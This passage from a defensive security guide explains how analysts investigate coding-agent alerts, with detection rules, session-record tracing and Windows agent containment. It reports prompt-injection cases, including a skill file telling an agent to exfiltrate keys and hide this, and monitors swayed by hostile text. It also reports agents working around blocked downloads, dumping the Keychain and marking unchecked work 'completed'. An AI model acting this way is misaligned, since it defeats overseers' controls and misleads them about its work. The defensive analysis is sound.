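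The researchers tested AgentSight on the staged README injection described earlier. It recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, few enough for a person to read. The second model returned a high-confidence attack score and an explanation that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

This is a single attack that the researchers designed themselves. They report no error rate and no results from ordinary builds, so the paper doesn't show how often AgentSight would flag a harmless project. Many real build instructions also include downloading and running things that the developer never mentioned. Chen and colleagues measured false alarms, but their detectors didn't have the prompts that Zheng, Yu and colleagues used. A test that used the prompts and measured false alarms would show how much knowing the request helps.

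AgentSight slowed Claude Code by 3.4% when exploring a repository, 4.9% when writing code and 0.4% when compiling, an average of 2.9%. Each task ran only three times with AgentSight and three times without, and the largest difference was about four seconds. In the AgentCgroup experiment, three runs of the same task differed by up to three minutes. The slowdown looks small, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

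Most companies don't run a tool like this. An analyst can do the same join by hand for a single alert, matching the model's replies in the session record to the system events in the EDR. The command text is usually the best field to match on, followed by the time.

### Tracing an instruction back to its source

If a tool call doesn't follow from the developer's request, the analyst looks for something else that asked for it:

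1. Find the tool call in the session record that matches the suspicious event.
2. Read backwards from it through everything the model received, looking for text that mentions the same file, address or command.
3. Note which file, web page or MCP server supplied that text.
4. Save the text exactly as the agent received it, because a web page may have changed since then.
5. If the text came from a repository, use the version history to find out who added it and when. Then search other repositories and machines for the same text.

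In the example, the line about the credentials file appeared in the output of `npm test`. The test program printed it, but the text might have come from a test file, an error message in an installed package, or data the test downloaded. Searching the project folder for the exact words would quickly find it in the first two cases, unless the program assembled the message from pieces.

System records can't always supply this link. In the 21 manipulated runs that Chen and colleagues examined, the planted content came from a file in only 13. In the other eight it arrived in a user message or over the network, so there was no file access to find. The chain from reading the file to making the change appeared in 12 of the 13 file-based runs, but also in all 13 matching clean runs. This chain shows only that the agent read a file before acting, which agents do all the time.

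An agent also reads some instruction files automatically. Claude Code, for example, loads a project's `CLAUDE.md` file at the start of a session. The analyst should read the versions of these files that were on the machine at the time, even if the session record shows no tool call that opened them.

In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), who work on threat intelligence at Google, sort the files that influence a coding agent into those that execute, instruct, connect and extend. Three of their examples would leave different traces.

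The first was a skill file, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It told the agent to send out keys and tokens as "maintenance" and not to mention this to the user. The agent's tool calls would show the theft, and the analyst could trace them back to the file. The file had been on VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files, for nearly two months with no detections, so a clean antivirus result is weak evidence that an instruction file is safe.

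The second example was a pair of settings files that made Claude Code send its prompts to an unknown company's server instead of Anthropic's, and turned off telemetry and error reports. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra point out that whoever runs such a server could also send back malicious instructions. These would arrive as the model's own reply, not in any file or web page. So if nothing the agent read explains its behaviour, the analyst should check which address `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` pointed to. Some companies legitimately use this setting to route traffic through their own gateway.

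The third was an editor task file, disguised as part of a coding challenge, that led to the download of outside code when a developer opened the project. Because the editor handles the file, the agent's session record might contain nothing about it, and the process tree would lead back to the editor.

### Instructions from an earlier session

The instruction may have entered the machine well before the session in the alert. An agent can save notes, settings or instructions in one session and read them in another, so if an attacker hijacked the first session, the second starts with the attacker's text in place. An analyst who reads only the record of the second session would find an ordinary request from the developer and an agent that seems to go wrong by itself.

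Checking whatever ran just before seems natural. Khan and K S tested this on their 45 sessions by linking two sessions if the second began within ten minutes after the first ended. They compared these links with links through files, where one session read a file that another had been the last to change.

The timing rule found seven pairs of sessions, six of which also shared a file. Shared files linked 24 pairs in total, so the timing rule found only a quarter of them. Across 292 individual links, the median gap between writing a file and reading it in another session was 8.8 days, and only 4.5% of the gaps were ten minutes or less.

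The study is limited to sessions from one workstation. Its 24 pairs are only those the file method found, with no separate check for pairs it missed. The method also matched files by path without comparing their contents, and an agent can read a file without following what it says.

Still, gaps of more than a week are a good reason to search by file. The analyst can use the EDR's file records or the repository's history to find the last session or process that wrote to each instruction, memory or settings file the agent used, however long ago. A company that keeps file events for only seven days would have lost the earlier write in at least half of the links that Khan and K S found.

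### Vague requests and edited records

Even a complete record may not show what the developer wanted. "Fix the failing upload test" could reasonably include checking whether the cloud keys have expired, or it could mean only changing the code. Later messages often help, for instance if the developer wrote "it's probably the login" a minute before the agent read the credentials file. If they don't, the analyst should ask the developer to describe the task before showing them the alert. Otherwise the developer may fit the explanation to the alert.

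The developer's account owns the session file, so an insider, malware or the agent itself could also have added or removed prompts. Comparing the file with exported telemetry and the EDR's launch events can reveal such edits. If the EDR recorded a command under the agent that is missing from the session file, the difference needs an explanation, although the command may have come from a hook, an MCP server or a script that the agent ran.

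Khan and K S also built a record that makes later edits visible. Each entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry breaks every hash after it. They altered one entry in the middle of a 42,398-event record, and a check of the hashes detected the change. Checking the whole record took about a third of a second, and the record was a fifth of the size of the original transcripts.

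A hash chain protects an entry only after it has been written. Someone who can rewrite the entire file can also recalculate the hashes, and the change could go undetected unless the company keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. If the agent's log was already false or incomplete, the chain would preserve the error. Brömme also distinguishes an intact record from a true or complete one.

### The agent's own explanation

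An analyst has to check an agent's description of its own work. Khan and K S looked at 322 to-do items that Copilot had marked as complete after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8%), there was no test, build or other check between the edit and the claim of completion. They also estimate that 23.4% of requests that led to code changes ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The work may still have been correct, but the word "completed" in a transcript didn't show that it had been checked.

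The explanation is even weaker in a hijacked session, because the attacker may have written part of it. The skill file Google found contained an instruction not to mention sending out the keys, and an agent that obeyed would have produced an ordinary summary.

Asking the agent afterwards why it read the credentials doesn't solve this. The model would write a new answer based on the same conversation, including any injected text. Reopening the session could also restart the attack, since the agent would have the instruction and its tools. It's safer to read a copy of the record.

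The same caution applies to models that monitor agents. AgentSight's second model takes the attacker's text as input. Brömme treats this as a separate way to attack a monitoring system, because the hostile text may also influence the monitor. If a monitoring model labels a session harmless, the analyst should confirm this from the commands and destinations.

### Privacy

Reading prompts is more intrusive than reading process names. Developers paste in customer data, ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, and sometimes use a work agent for personal questions. Storing every prompt centrally also creates a valuable target for attackers.

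Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Of these records, 208 contained strings that matched the format of a real access token, with five different tokens among them. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were prompts that a person had written, while 654 were messages from the agent and 628 were arguments it had passed to tools. Leaving out the text of prompts therefore does very little to reduce the risk of exporting credentials if the company still exports the shell commands.

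Their own record avoids the problem by storing no text, and it contained no credential matches. But it also can't show what the developer asked for. A company has to decide in advance how much of the evidence to keep.

A company can reasonably export identifiers, times, tool names and approval decisions all the time, and collect the full text from the machine only when an alert requires it. But an attacker who deletes the session file also deletes the only copy of the prompt. For machines with access to production systems, this risk may justify storing the text centrally, with strict limits on who can read it and for how long. Developers should know about this before it starts.

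A session record that an analyst adds to a case file may contain working passwords. The team should restrict access to the file and replace any credentials it finds there. The analyst rarely needs the whole record at first. For the credentials alert, the analyst can start with the developer's request and the results the model received just before 10:14:33, and read further back only if these don't explain the command.

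## Comparing the agent's access with its task

The session record shows that the developer typed "fix the failing upload test" and that Claude Code then printed the cloud keys. The analyst now has to judge whether the task explains the access. It helps to think of three sets of actions:

- Reach is everything the account can open, run or connect to.
- Permission is the part of that reach which the organisation's policy lets an agent use.
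- Need is the part that the current task requires.

Ideally, each set fits inside the one before it:

need ⊆ permission ⊆ reach

The sets contain actions, not just files, because reading a file and changing it are different kinds of access. Microsoft's October 2026 announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to read and change the website's code, and it may need to read the production server's configuration to see how the site runs. It doesn't need to change that configuration, but an agent without limits might decide that changing it is the fastest way to finish, and break the live site.

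In practice the sets often don't nest, and each mismatch calls for a different check.

| Where the access falls | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Needed and permitted | Ordinary work | Whether the result also makes sense |
| Permitted but not needed | Exploration, overreach or a hijack | What the agent read just before |
| Reachable but not permitted | A breach of policy, whoever was steering | Whether the developer asked for it |
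| Attempted but out of reach | A mistake, or an attempt to gain more rights | What the agent tried after the refusal |
| Needed but not permitted | A task that nobody can finish within the rules | Whether the agent found a way around them, and whether the owner would allow an exception |
| Needed but out of reach | A developer who lacks the necessary rights | Whether the agent used somebody else's credentials |

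The last two rows cover problems that start before the agent does anything wrong. For example, if the developer's account can't access the storage that the upload test uses, the agent may look for a key that can. Many of the overreach cases that Anthropic reported in October began with a task the agent could not complete as instructed.

### Sorting the access for one task

Suppose the upload test sends a small file to a cloud storage folder, called a bucket, that the company keeps for testing. The analyst can sort what happened during the session like this:

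| | Expected | Explainable | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The project's code, tests and settings; temporary files; the agent's own session record | A shared library in a neighbouring project; the package manager's settings in the home folder | Browser profiles; another customer's project; the folder of SSH keys |
| Credentials | The agent's own login; the test program's use of the test bucket's key | The agent reading the test bucket's key itself | Production keys; tokens for services that have nothing to do with uploads |
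| Destinations | The model service; the package registry; a test server on the same machine | The storage provider's documentation; the code host of a library that the test uses | A public tunnel into the developer's machine; a file-sharing site; an unknown server |
| Lasting changes | Edits inside the project | A new package in the project's list; a commit on a new branch | A background job that starts at login; a new line in the shell's startup file; looser settings for the agent itself |

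An item is explainable if it has a plausible reason that the analyst hasn't confirmed yet. The analyst normally confirms the reason from the session record. For example, if the test failed with an error inside the shared library, the agent had a reason to open that library. If nothing in the record supports the reason, the analyst should treat the item as unexplained.

The credentials row depends on which process read the key. The test program needs the key to upload anything, so its access is part of the task. The agent can run the test without seeing the key, so it doesn't normally need to read it.

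An agent might have a legitimate reason to print `~/.aws/credentials`, such as checking whether a key still works. To judge this, the analyst can look at what else the file holds and whether the agent had a narrower option. The file can contain keys for several cloud accounts, and `cat` prints them all. To check one key, the agent could have run `aws sts get-caller-identity`, which reports the account that a key belongs to without showing the key. An agent that prints the whole file may only be careless, but it has gone further than the check required.

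The third detail is what happened around the read. Baker, the AttackIQ executive, told IT Brew that looking at what came before and after an attempted access helps separate legitimate agents from malicious ones. Here, the analyst would look for later commands that used the keys, and check the cloud provider's logs for any use of them from another address.

Even if the explanation is innocent, the keys have gone to the model service and into the session record, so the team may decide to replace them and still close the alert as ordinary work.

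### Two credential reads that Elastic saw

Whether a credential read fits an agent's task depends heavily on whose credentials the agent reads. In one case from Elastic, Claude Code ran `security`, Apple's command-line tool for the macOS Keychain, which stores passwords and tokens in encrypted form. The command requested only Claude Code's own login token and printed it as text. Elastic notes that this is documented, expected behaviour, although the command looks alarming in a list and triggered an Elastic rule that records the child processes of AI tools. Claude Code has to log in to its model service whatever the developer asks for, so it needs the token for every task.

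In the other case, on a different machine, a Cursor agent session tried to dump the Keychain in decrypted form and extract tokens for Linear, a project-tracking service, and for MCP servers. Endpoint controls blocked the attempt. Claude Code had requested one item that it had stored itself, whereas this session tried to open the whole Keychain to find credentials for other services.

The Cursor session's attempt could have been innocent, since an agent trying to repair a broken connection to Linear might well look for the token. Elastic doesn't report what the developer had asked for, so the case could be overreach or a hijack. Blocking it was right either way, because a full dump exposes every other secret in the store.

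Malware can run the same command that Claude Code uses to read its token from the Keychain, and get the same token, so the command alone doesn't show that the read is legitimate. *Skipping the lock*, by the security company Silverfort, explains that the Keychain normally lets the program that created an item read it without asking the user. Claude Code creates its item through the `security` tool, so the Keychain lets that tool read it, and any program running under the developer's account can call the tool. Silverfort confirmed this on Claude Code 2.1.185.

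Silverfort recommends using process lineage to tell the reads apart. Legitimate reads trace back to the Claude program, while a read that starts from an editor extension or a package's install script is suspicious. This would not catch a hijacked Claude Code, because its commands also trace back to the Claude program. The session record should help in that case. Claude Code doesn't need the model to request its login, so if the read appears in the record as a tool call, the analyst should find out why the model requested it.

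An agent's own credentials can also be hard to separate from other people's. According to Silverfort, the Keychain item may hold tokens for connected MCP servers along with Claude Code's login, so reading it once can also give access to the company's code host or document store.

Anthropic initially closed Silverfort's report, reasoning that programs under the same account already trust each other fully, so restricting the item to one program would add no meaningful boundary. It later said it was tracking a tighter restriction as an extra layer of defence. For an analyst, Anthropic's original reasoning means that a program's account determines what it can read, so the fact that another program can read the token is not evidence that it should.

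To sort such reads quickly, the analyst needs to know where each agent keeps its login. Claude Code keeps it in `~/.claude/.credentials.json` on Linux and in the equivalent folder on Windows, unless the setting `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` moves it. Codex can keep its login in `.codex/auth.json`, according to SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a study of the data that agents leave on a machine. It is routine for Codex to read its own file, but Claude Code reading that file while fixing an upload test would need an explanation.

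### Why scope is a weak signal by itself

Ownership is less clear for most files than for a login token. An agent normally has all of the developer's rights, so the operating system allows any read the developer could make, and no log entry shows when the agent left its task. The analyst has to work out afterwards which of the successful reads fell outside the task.

Malware activity can resemble an agent's ordinary work. The security company Field Effect found AMOS Stealer, which steals data from Macs, on a machine where a Cursor agent had run all the malicious commands. It notes that downloading scripts and opening many files quickly are consistent with an ordinary agent session. The first clue was that the agent had downloaded and run a file from an untrusted source. The domain had also appeared in an earlier campaign that used fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code. In this case,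 the domain the agent contacted was more informative than the amount of file access.

A hijacked agent can also use only the access its task requires. If injected text told the agent to add a hidden flaw to the upload code, the agent would only have to edit files the developer wanted it to edit. Expected access is a reason to doubt that an agent stole credentials, but it doesn't show whether the agent's code is safe.

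Scope is a stronger signal when the agent's permissions closely match what its task requires. If the agent can open only one project and one test bucket, the system blocks access to anything else and can record the attempt. Ordinary sessions would produce few such refusals, so each one would deserve more attention than a successful read does today.

### Separate accounts on Windows

Giving the agent its own account is the most direct way to distinguish its actions from the developer's, because the account name in the log then shows who acted. In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* announced such accounts, starting with Copilot Actions, an assistant that clicks and types in ordinary applications.

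Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview feature that is off by default and that only an administrator can turn on. An agent's account has limited access to the user's profile folder, but can request access to six folders inside it: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later preview versions let the user choose for each agent whether Windows always allows this access, asks every time or never allows it.

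These rules would probably have prevented the credentials alert, because the `.aws` folder sits directly in the profile, outside the six folders. But Microsoft's Visual Studio puts new projects in `source\repos` by default, which is also outside the six, so a coding agent with only these rights might be unable to open the code it was supposed to fix.

Microsoft has since added a more flexible system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in which a developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that an agent may use and the operating system enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two main forms:

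- Process isolation keeps the agent's commands in the developer's own session but restricts the files and network domains they can use.
- Session isolation gives the agent a different account and a separate desktop, and Windows attributes everything from that session to the agent's account.

Session isolation would help an analyst more than process isolation, since even a plain file log would separate the agent's activity from the developer's. But Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because developers need quick responses. Process isolation limits what the agent can access, though the logs may still show the developer's name.

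MXC became generally available on October 7, 2026. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists GitHub Copilot and Codex among the products that support it, with Claude Code due to follow. On a Windows 11 machine, the protection covers only agents whose makers have built MXC in, and only the work those agents run inside a container. Central control was also incomplete at launch. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that Microsoft would "soon" let companies manage these containers through Intune, its device-management service.

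According to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, a coding agent runs in the user's session, and Windows can tag its processes for attribution. Microsoft Entra, the company's service for accounts and sign-ins, "will help" tell the agent's actions from the user's. An analyst investigating a coding agent on Windows should therefore still expect most records to show the developer's account.

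### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

A Windows account controls what an agent can do on the machine. Entra Agent ID, a separate product, gives an agent its own identity for signing in to company services. It became generally available on May 1, 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). Companies create these identities from templates called blueprints, which set the permissions for a class of agents. Microsoft says that disabling a blueprint immediately shuts down every agent based on it, which could save a security team a lot of time during an incident.

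Agents built on Microsoft platforms such as Copilot Studio can receive an Agent ID automatically. A coding agent that a developer installs and starts from a terminal doesn't come with one, so unless the company sets up an identity for it, it will use whatever logins it finds under the developer's account.

An agent with its own identity can still have broad access. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports a test in which agent identities could hold roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as powerful as Owner, which includes the right to give other people access. The tester found no restriction on these roles. Such an identity would make the log clearer, but the agent could do more damage than most employees.

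On October 19, Microsoft announced a way to narrow these permissions. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), the agent receives only the access its work requires, for a limited time, and Entra reduces or removes that access when the task changes or ends. A company could also block a risky agent from writing data while still letting it read. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* adds that a team could contain an agent without locking out the employee. This would keep an agent's access close to what its task requires, but it relies on the service judging those requirements correctly, which analysts find hard.

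### Narrow credentials, sandboxes and declared scope

A company can narrow an agent's access without any of these products. For the upload test, it could issue a key that writes only to the test bucket and expires after an hour. If the agent printed that key, the exposure would be small. If somebody tried the key on a production bucket, the cloud provider would refuse the request and could log it.

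Whoever sets this up should check what renews the key. Silverfort tested a gateway that companies can place between Claude Code and its model service. Sessions lasted about an hour, but the machine also stored a refresh credential, which a program can exchange for new sessions. A thief who copied that credential could keep renewing access until the company disabled the account.

A sandbox limits what an agent can access on the machine. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, recommends that Claude Code users turn on the sandbox, add rules that deny reads of credential folders, and set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false so that tools such as Docker can't bypass the sandbox. A sandbox may not cover everything an agent starts (Codex's leaves out MCP tools), so the analyst should check which processes ran inside it.

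Clubic describes three MXC modes that help a team find the right limits by experimenting. Enforcement mode blocks anything outside the allowlist. Learning mode also blocks it, and writes each refused attempt to a report. Permissive mode allows the action and records it, so a team can run typical tasks and see what they use before setting limits. These reports exist only for process containers on Windows. An analyst who finds one has to check the mode, because in permissive mode an entry outside the allowlist records something the agent actually did, not a refused attempt.

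The team can also write down the scope before the work starts. For the upload test, a declaration might look like this:

```
Task          fix the failing upload test
Folders       ~/work/uploader        read and write
              ~/work/shared-lib      read only
Credentials   test bucket key        expires 12:00
Destinations  model service, package registry, test bucket
Lasting       commits to branch fix-upload
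```

With this declaration on file, the analyst doesn't have to infer what access the task needed from one vague sentence, and the developer can't expand the declared access after the alert. Reading `~/.aws/credentials` is clearly outside it, even if the agent had a sensible motive. The declaration should be stored where the agent can't edit it. It's only useful if developers can fill it in quickly, so a company would probably prepare one for each project and change it only for unusual tasks.

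### Should the agent stop when it leaves its scope?

Brian Golumbeck of the security company Optiv told IT Brew that if an agent does something outside its scope, or tries to, "you should kill it". He said a milder option is to refuse the action or ask somebody whether to allow it.

There are good reasons to be strict. Baker warned that an attacker's agent might behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. If the two look the same, waiting for proof gives the attacker time. His colleague Paul Reid stressed how fast agents work. A session that starts thirty shells in a few minutes can do a lot while an analyst reads the prompt. Stopping an agent is also less serious than suspending an employee, because nobody is accused of anything and the developer can usually resume the conversation later.

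The objection is that real tasks often need access that nobody foresaw. A developer who asks an agent to find out why a test fails doesn't know the cause, which might be a bug in the shared library, an expired key or a setting on the test server. The access the agent needs may become clear only when the problem is fixed. Clubic makes the same point about MXC, where an agent can get stuck without a file or service that its task requires. If a company ends the session every time an agent needs unforeseen access, developers will ask for wider limits or use an agent that the company doesn't control. If it asks for approval every time, people will approve requests without checking them, as the 93% acceptance rate that Anthropic found suggests.

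Ending a session can also do harm or achieve little. An agent stopped halfway through a database change may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished. A background job it has already installed will keep running.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the company treats refusing an action and ending a session as separate decisions. Refusing does little harm, since the agent can report the problem and the developer can grant the access if the task needs it. An attempt to read the shared library without permission would justify only a refusal. Ending the session makes sense for actions that could do serious damage before anybody reviews them, such as dumping the Keychain, contacting an unknown server while holding credentials or installing a job that survives a restart.

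The agent's behavior after being denied access is also useful evidence. An agent that explains the problem and waits is behaving as the company would want. If it tries a different tool to read the same credentials, or looks for another key, it is working around the limit, and the team should stop it even if the original request was harmless. After stopping it, the analyst still needs to find out whether the agent was overreaching or following someone else's instructions.

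## Writing detection rules that cover agents

An analyst learns that an agent has strayed from its task only if a rule flags or blocks the action. Most behavioural rules on a developer's machine were written before coding agents existed, and agents now trigger them during ordinary work. For each noisy rule, a security team has to decide whether to rewrite it, exempt agents from it, or keep it and accept the extra alerts.

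### Sophos's week of agent alerts

Sophos, which makes EDR software, measured which of its rules agents trigger, using seven days of records from its behavioural engine on Windows in June 2026. It looked at rules that fired in processes beneath an AI agent and counted the machines on which each rule fired, so a laptop on which a rule fired 200 times counts once. The figures measure how widespread each kind of hit was, but not how many alerts analysts had to read.

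Some of Sophos's rules block an action, while silent rules only record it. Credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocking hits, and execution (running code in ways that attackers favour) for 28.8%. Another 4.1% came from a feature that blocked little-known programs, none of which appeared malicious in the cases Sophos examined. Most of the silent hits were for evasion (attempts to avoid notice), at 38.5%, and command and control (contact between a compromised machine and its attacker), at 34.0%. Sophos attributes these to the agents' network calls, child processes and command-line patterns, which overlap with those of intruders.

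It describes four cases in detail:

- **The browser skill.** This is the GStack case, in which an add-on for Claude Code decrypted browser data. The rule that fired looks for processes that use the Data Protection API, a Windows encryption service, to decrypt credentials saved in a browser. It produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. Sophos thinks the activity was harmless browser automation but that the rule was right to fire.
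- **The credential script.** This is the Claude Code session that ran without approval prompts and read browser data. The Python script it used was called `decrypt_wp_pass.py`.
- **The repeated downloads.** Codex tried to fetch the Python installer from python.org with `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that attackers often use for downloads. A rule blocked it at 06:47:35 and again a second later, when Codex tried a different output path. About ten minutes later, Codex tried several more variations and then switched to `bitsadmin`, another Windows tool, which a different rule blocked.
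- **The startup-folder script.** Cursor used PowerShell to write a script into the folder of programs that Windows starts at login, and a rule blocked it. The file name suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't confirm what it was for.

Sophos notes that switching tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. Codex's behaviour looks like a workaround that should make a team stop an agent. But if the block produced only a generic error, the model may have treated it as a technical fault. If the block gives a clear message, such as "company policy forbids downloads through certutil", a later workaround is much stronger evidence of overreach.

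The study covers one vendor's customers, on Windows, for one week. Sophos gives percentages without the number of machines, so its figures can't show how often agents trigger alerts on a typical developer's laptop. Sophos describes the shift as small but the trend as clear, although a single week can't show a trend. The monthly rise in AI-related alerts that the security company Intezer reported in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* is better evidence of a trend.

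### Rewriting the rule before exempting anyone

Sophos concludes that some rules need tuning for known agents, while others should keep firing because the activity is risky whoever starts it. It has already tuned a rule, more than five years old, that detected a string-formatting technique attackers use to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents had begun to write PowerShell with similar formatting.

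Sometimes a noisy rule is imprecise, and correcting it reduces false alerts from every program. In one case Intezer describes, Codex triggered an alert for a possible reverse shell, a shell on the victim's machine that connects out to an attacker. The PowerShell command was actually looking for a free port on the developer's own machine so it could start a Python script. A team could make this rule ignore connections that stay on the machine, without an exception for Codex. The team would still need a separate rule for tunnels, which can make a local program reachable from the internet.

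If a more precise rule still fires on ordinary agent work, the team has five main choices.

**Exempting everything beneath a trusted agent** is the quickest way to reduce noise, but it also exempts attackers who run commands through that agent. Intezer's data seem to support the exemption. Of about 73,000 AI-related alerts, roughly 15 (0.02%) were real attacks. These were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, and none was a compromise caused by a company's own agent. But DQ Channels reported confirmed intrusions in which attackers ran commands through Claude Code and the ChatGPT application, which the exemption would have covered. It would also have covered the attackers' session in an Nx-style attack if the developer's agent had installed the package.

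The exemption would also hide dangerous behaviour that a security team would want to know about even though no attacker is involved. Intezer found an AI code editor that had opened a tunnel from a developer's machine to the public internet, and an agent that had written the whole macOS Keychain to a temporary file to read one token.

The team can identify a harmless action that causes much of the noise and exempt only that exact pattern. This takes more work, and the exemption can stop matching when the agent changes.

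**Lowering the severity** keeps the alert, but analysts read it later. This suits alerts labeled as more dangerous than they are. At one of Intezer's customers, a single detection produced 55% of the alerts with a "critical" verdict. It flagged an agent for using `Expand.exe`, a Windows tool for unpacking files, while setting up a shell environment.

Elastic (2026) published a rule that looks for an AI tool among the ancestors of any process that has raised an alert in Elastic's endpoint product. It gives matches "critical" severity and a risk score of 99. Elastic reasons that such an alert can indicate prompt injection, a malicious skill or a compromised package. On a team with many developers, the rule could put a harmless installer at the top of the alert queue, so it makes most sense where the underlying alerts are already accurate.

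The rule recognises AI tools by process name, which is easy to fake. This does little harm here because a matching name raises the alert's severity, so malware named `claude` would only trigger a more severe alert. If the rule exempted processes by name instead, it would miss that malware.

A rule can record a weak hit without alerting anyone, and a second rule can then raise an alert if other signs appear nearby. Elastic calls the first kind of rule a building block, and has one that records the child processes of AI tools.

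The Mac where Elastic found the LaunchAgent shows why this is useful. On July 20, 2026, Elastic's software flagged tunnelling and VPN programs, which often have legitimate uses. Building-block hits jumped two days later. On July 23, shells under Claude Code sent a password to a public tunnel address, opened another tunnel to a program on the laptop, and installed LaunchAgents to keep the access running. Several rules fired, but none covered the whole sequence. Elastic says the activity could have been a developer remotely managing a local dashboard or something more serious. It advises against closing such alerts just because Claude or Cursor is in the process tree.

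**A rule can block an action no matter who performs it.** For example, it can stop all writes to the startup folder, including those by agents. This works best for actions that developers rarely need. Prempti, an experimental open-source project, applies rules of this kind to an agent's tool calls. *Introducing Prempti* (Grasso, CNCF, 2026) presents it as a way to bring Falco, an established open-source detection tool, to coding agents, and reports that people were still working out the right default policies in May.

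### The cost of an exemption

Suppose a company has a rule that fires when a built-in Windows tool downloads a program. It fires 40 times a week on processes started by approved agents, and 1 hit in 200 is malicious. Over a year, that is 2,080 hits, of which about 10 are malicious. In 30 of the 40 weekly hits, Claude Code is downloading the Python installer from python.org, which is harmless.

The table assumes that each alert takes ten minutes to check. For stored hits, it also assumes that a second suspicious sign follows within an hour in 1 of 20 harmless cases and 8 of 10 real ones. All these numbers are invented.

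| Choice | Alerts a year | Real cases among them | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rule alone | 2,080 | 10 | About 350 hours of checking |
| Exempt everything beneath the agent | 0 | 0 | All 10 real cases go unnoticed |
| Exempt the python.org downloads | 520 | 10 | About 87 hours of checking, plus upkeep of the exemption |
| Lower the severity | 2,080 | 10 | Real cases wait longer for an analyst |
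| Store hits and alert on a second sign | About 110 | 8 | 2 real cases go unnoticed |
| Block every hit | 2,080 | 10 | About 2,070 interruptions to ordinary work |

Exempting the python.org downloads leaves 10 alerts a week, of which 1 in 50 is real, or about one every five weeks. The team does a quarter of the work and still gets an alert for every real case. Analysts are also more likely to take the rule seriously if they review about 50 alerts for each real one instead of 200.

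If the company both exempted the python.org downloads and stored the other hits until a second sign appeared, it would get about 34 alerts a year, 8 of them real. But it would miss the same two cases as before, so this is a poor choice for a rule whose real cases are very damaging.

The result depends heavily on how common real attacks are. If only 0.02% of the hits were real, as in Intezer's data for AI-related alerts, the company would have one real case about every two and a half years. Exempting the whole agent tree would then save roughly 350 hours a year but miss that case. A company might accept this for a download rule, particularly if another rule would catch the downloaded program when it runs. This would be much harder to accept for a rule that protects production credentials.

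### Making an exemption narrow

The python.org exemption is fairly safe because an intruder who takes over Claude Code gains very little by downloading the genuine Python installer. It is better to exempt an action because it is harmless than because the agent is trusted, since an attacker may be directing a genuine agent.

The team could write the exemption like this:

```
Rule         a built-in Windows tool downloads a program
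Exempt when all of these are true:
  Ancestor   claude.exe, valid signature from "Anthropic, PBC"
  Tool       certutil.exe in the Windows system folder
  Host       exactly www.python.org, over HTTPS
  File       valid signature from the Python Software Foundation
Review by    March 1, 2027
```

The host condition has to compare the whole hostname, because a rule that only searched the command line for "python.org" would also match an attacker's address containing that text. The file condition protects against a wrong program being downloaded from the expected address, but the EDR can check it only after the download. A rule that blocks downloads before they begin can't use this condition, so the team would need to check the file before it runs.

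The Hacker News (2026), in an article on the Sophos study, suggests limiting execution rules by the agent's parent process, its workspace or temporary folder, or the reputation of the download's source. A rule that checks only the parent process would exempt every process beneath the agent, and any program running under the developer's account can usually write to the same temporary folder. The download's source is a better indicator of whether the action is harmful. The article advises against similar exemptions for reading browser credentials or Credential Manager, which remains dangerous when an agent does it.

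Some detection tools can also limit an exemption to a particular project. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields for the agent's name, the session's working folder and the folder's resolved path. The resolved path is safer because a link inside an approved folder can point outside it.

### Sysdig's four rules

The rules discussed so far predate agents. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote four new ones for Sysdig, each based on something visible to the operating system. They first had to work out how to recognise each agent's processes, which they describe as harder than writing the rules.

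| Rule | What triggers it | A likely innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installation | A package manager or installer starts a process that matches a known agent | A developer installs an approved agent |
| Access to an agent's settings | A process outside the agent's own family reads or writes its configuration folder | Backup software copies the home folder |
| Sensitive file read | An agent's process opens a protected file, such as one holding credentials | The developer asked the agent to check a key |
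| Safety bypass | An agent starts with an option that turns off its safety controls | Unattended work in an isolated container |

The rule for sensitive files would fire when Claude Code ran `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, whether the model had decided by itself to check the keys or had followed text planted in a README or a reply from an MCP server. Hernández and Lo Prete deliberately base their rules on the outcome because different attacks can lead to the same file read. A rule written to recognise one type of injected text could miss the next type. The analyst still has to find out why the agent read the file.

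The rule for agent settings covers a different threat, other software stealing the agent's login or changing its instructions. It needs careful exceptions because several legitimate programs can share a folder, as Claude Code's editor extensions and desktop application do with `~/.claude`. Elastic's *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* reduces false alarms by firing only when a process changes such a file for the first time within a set period. But it could miss a program that was already making malicious changes when that period began.

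The safety-bypass rule will be noisy at companies where developers often turn off approval prompts. In Intezer's data, sessions with prompts turned off were the largest source of false positives. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* covers the same behaviour. A company that doesn't want anyone to use bypass options can disable them through managed settings and treat any remaining hit as serious. A company that allows them in containers could exempt those containers and keep the rule for ordinary laptops.

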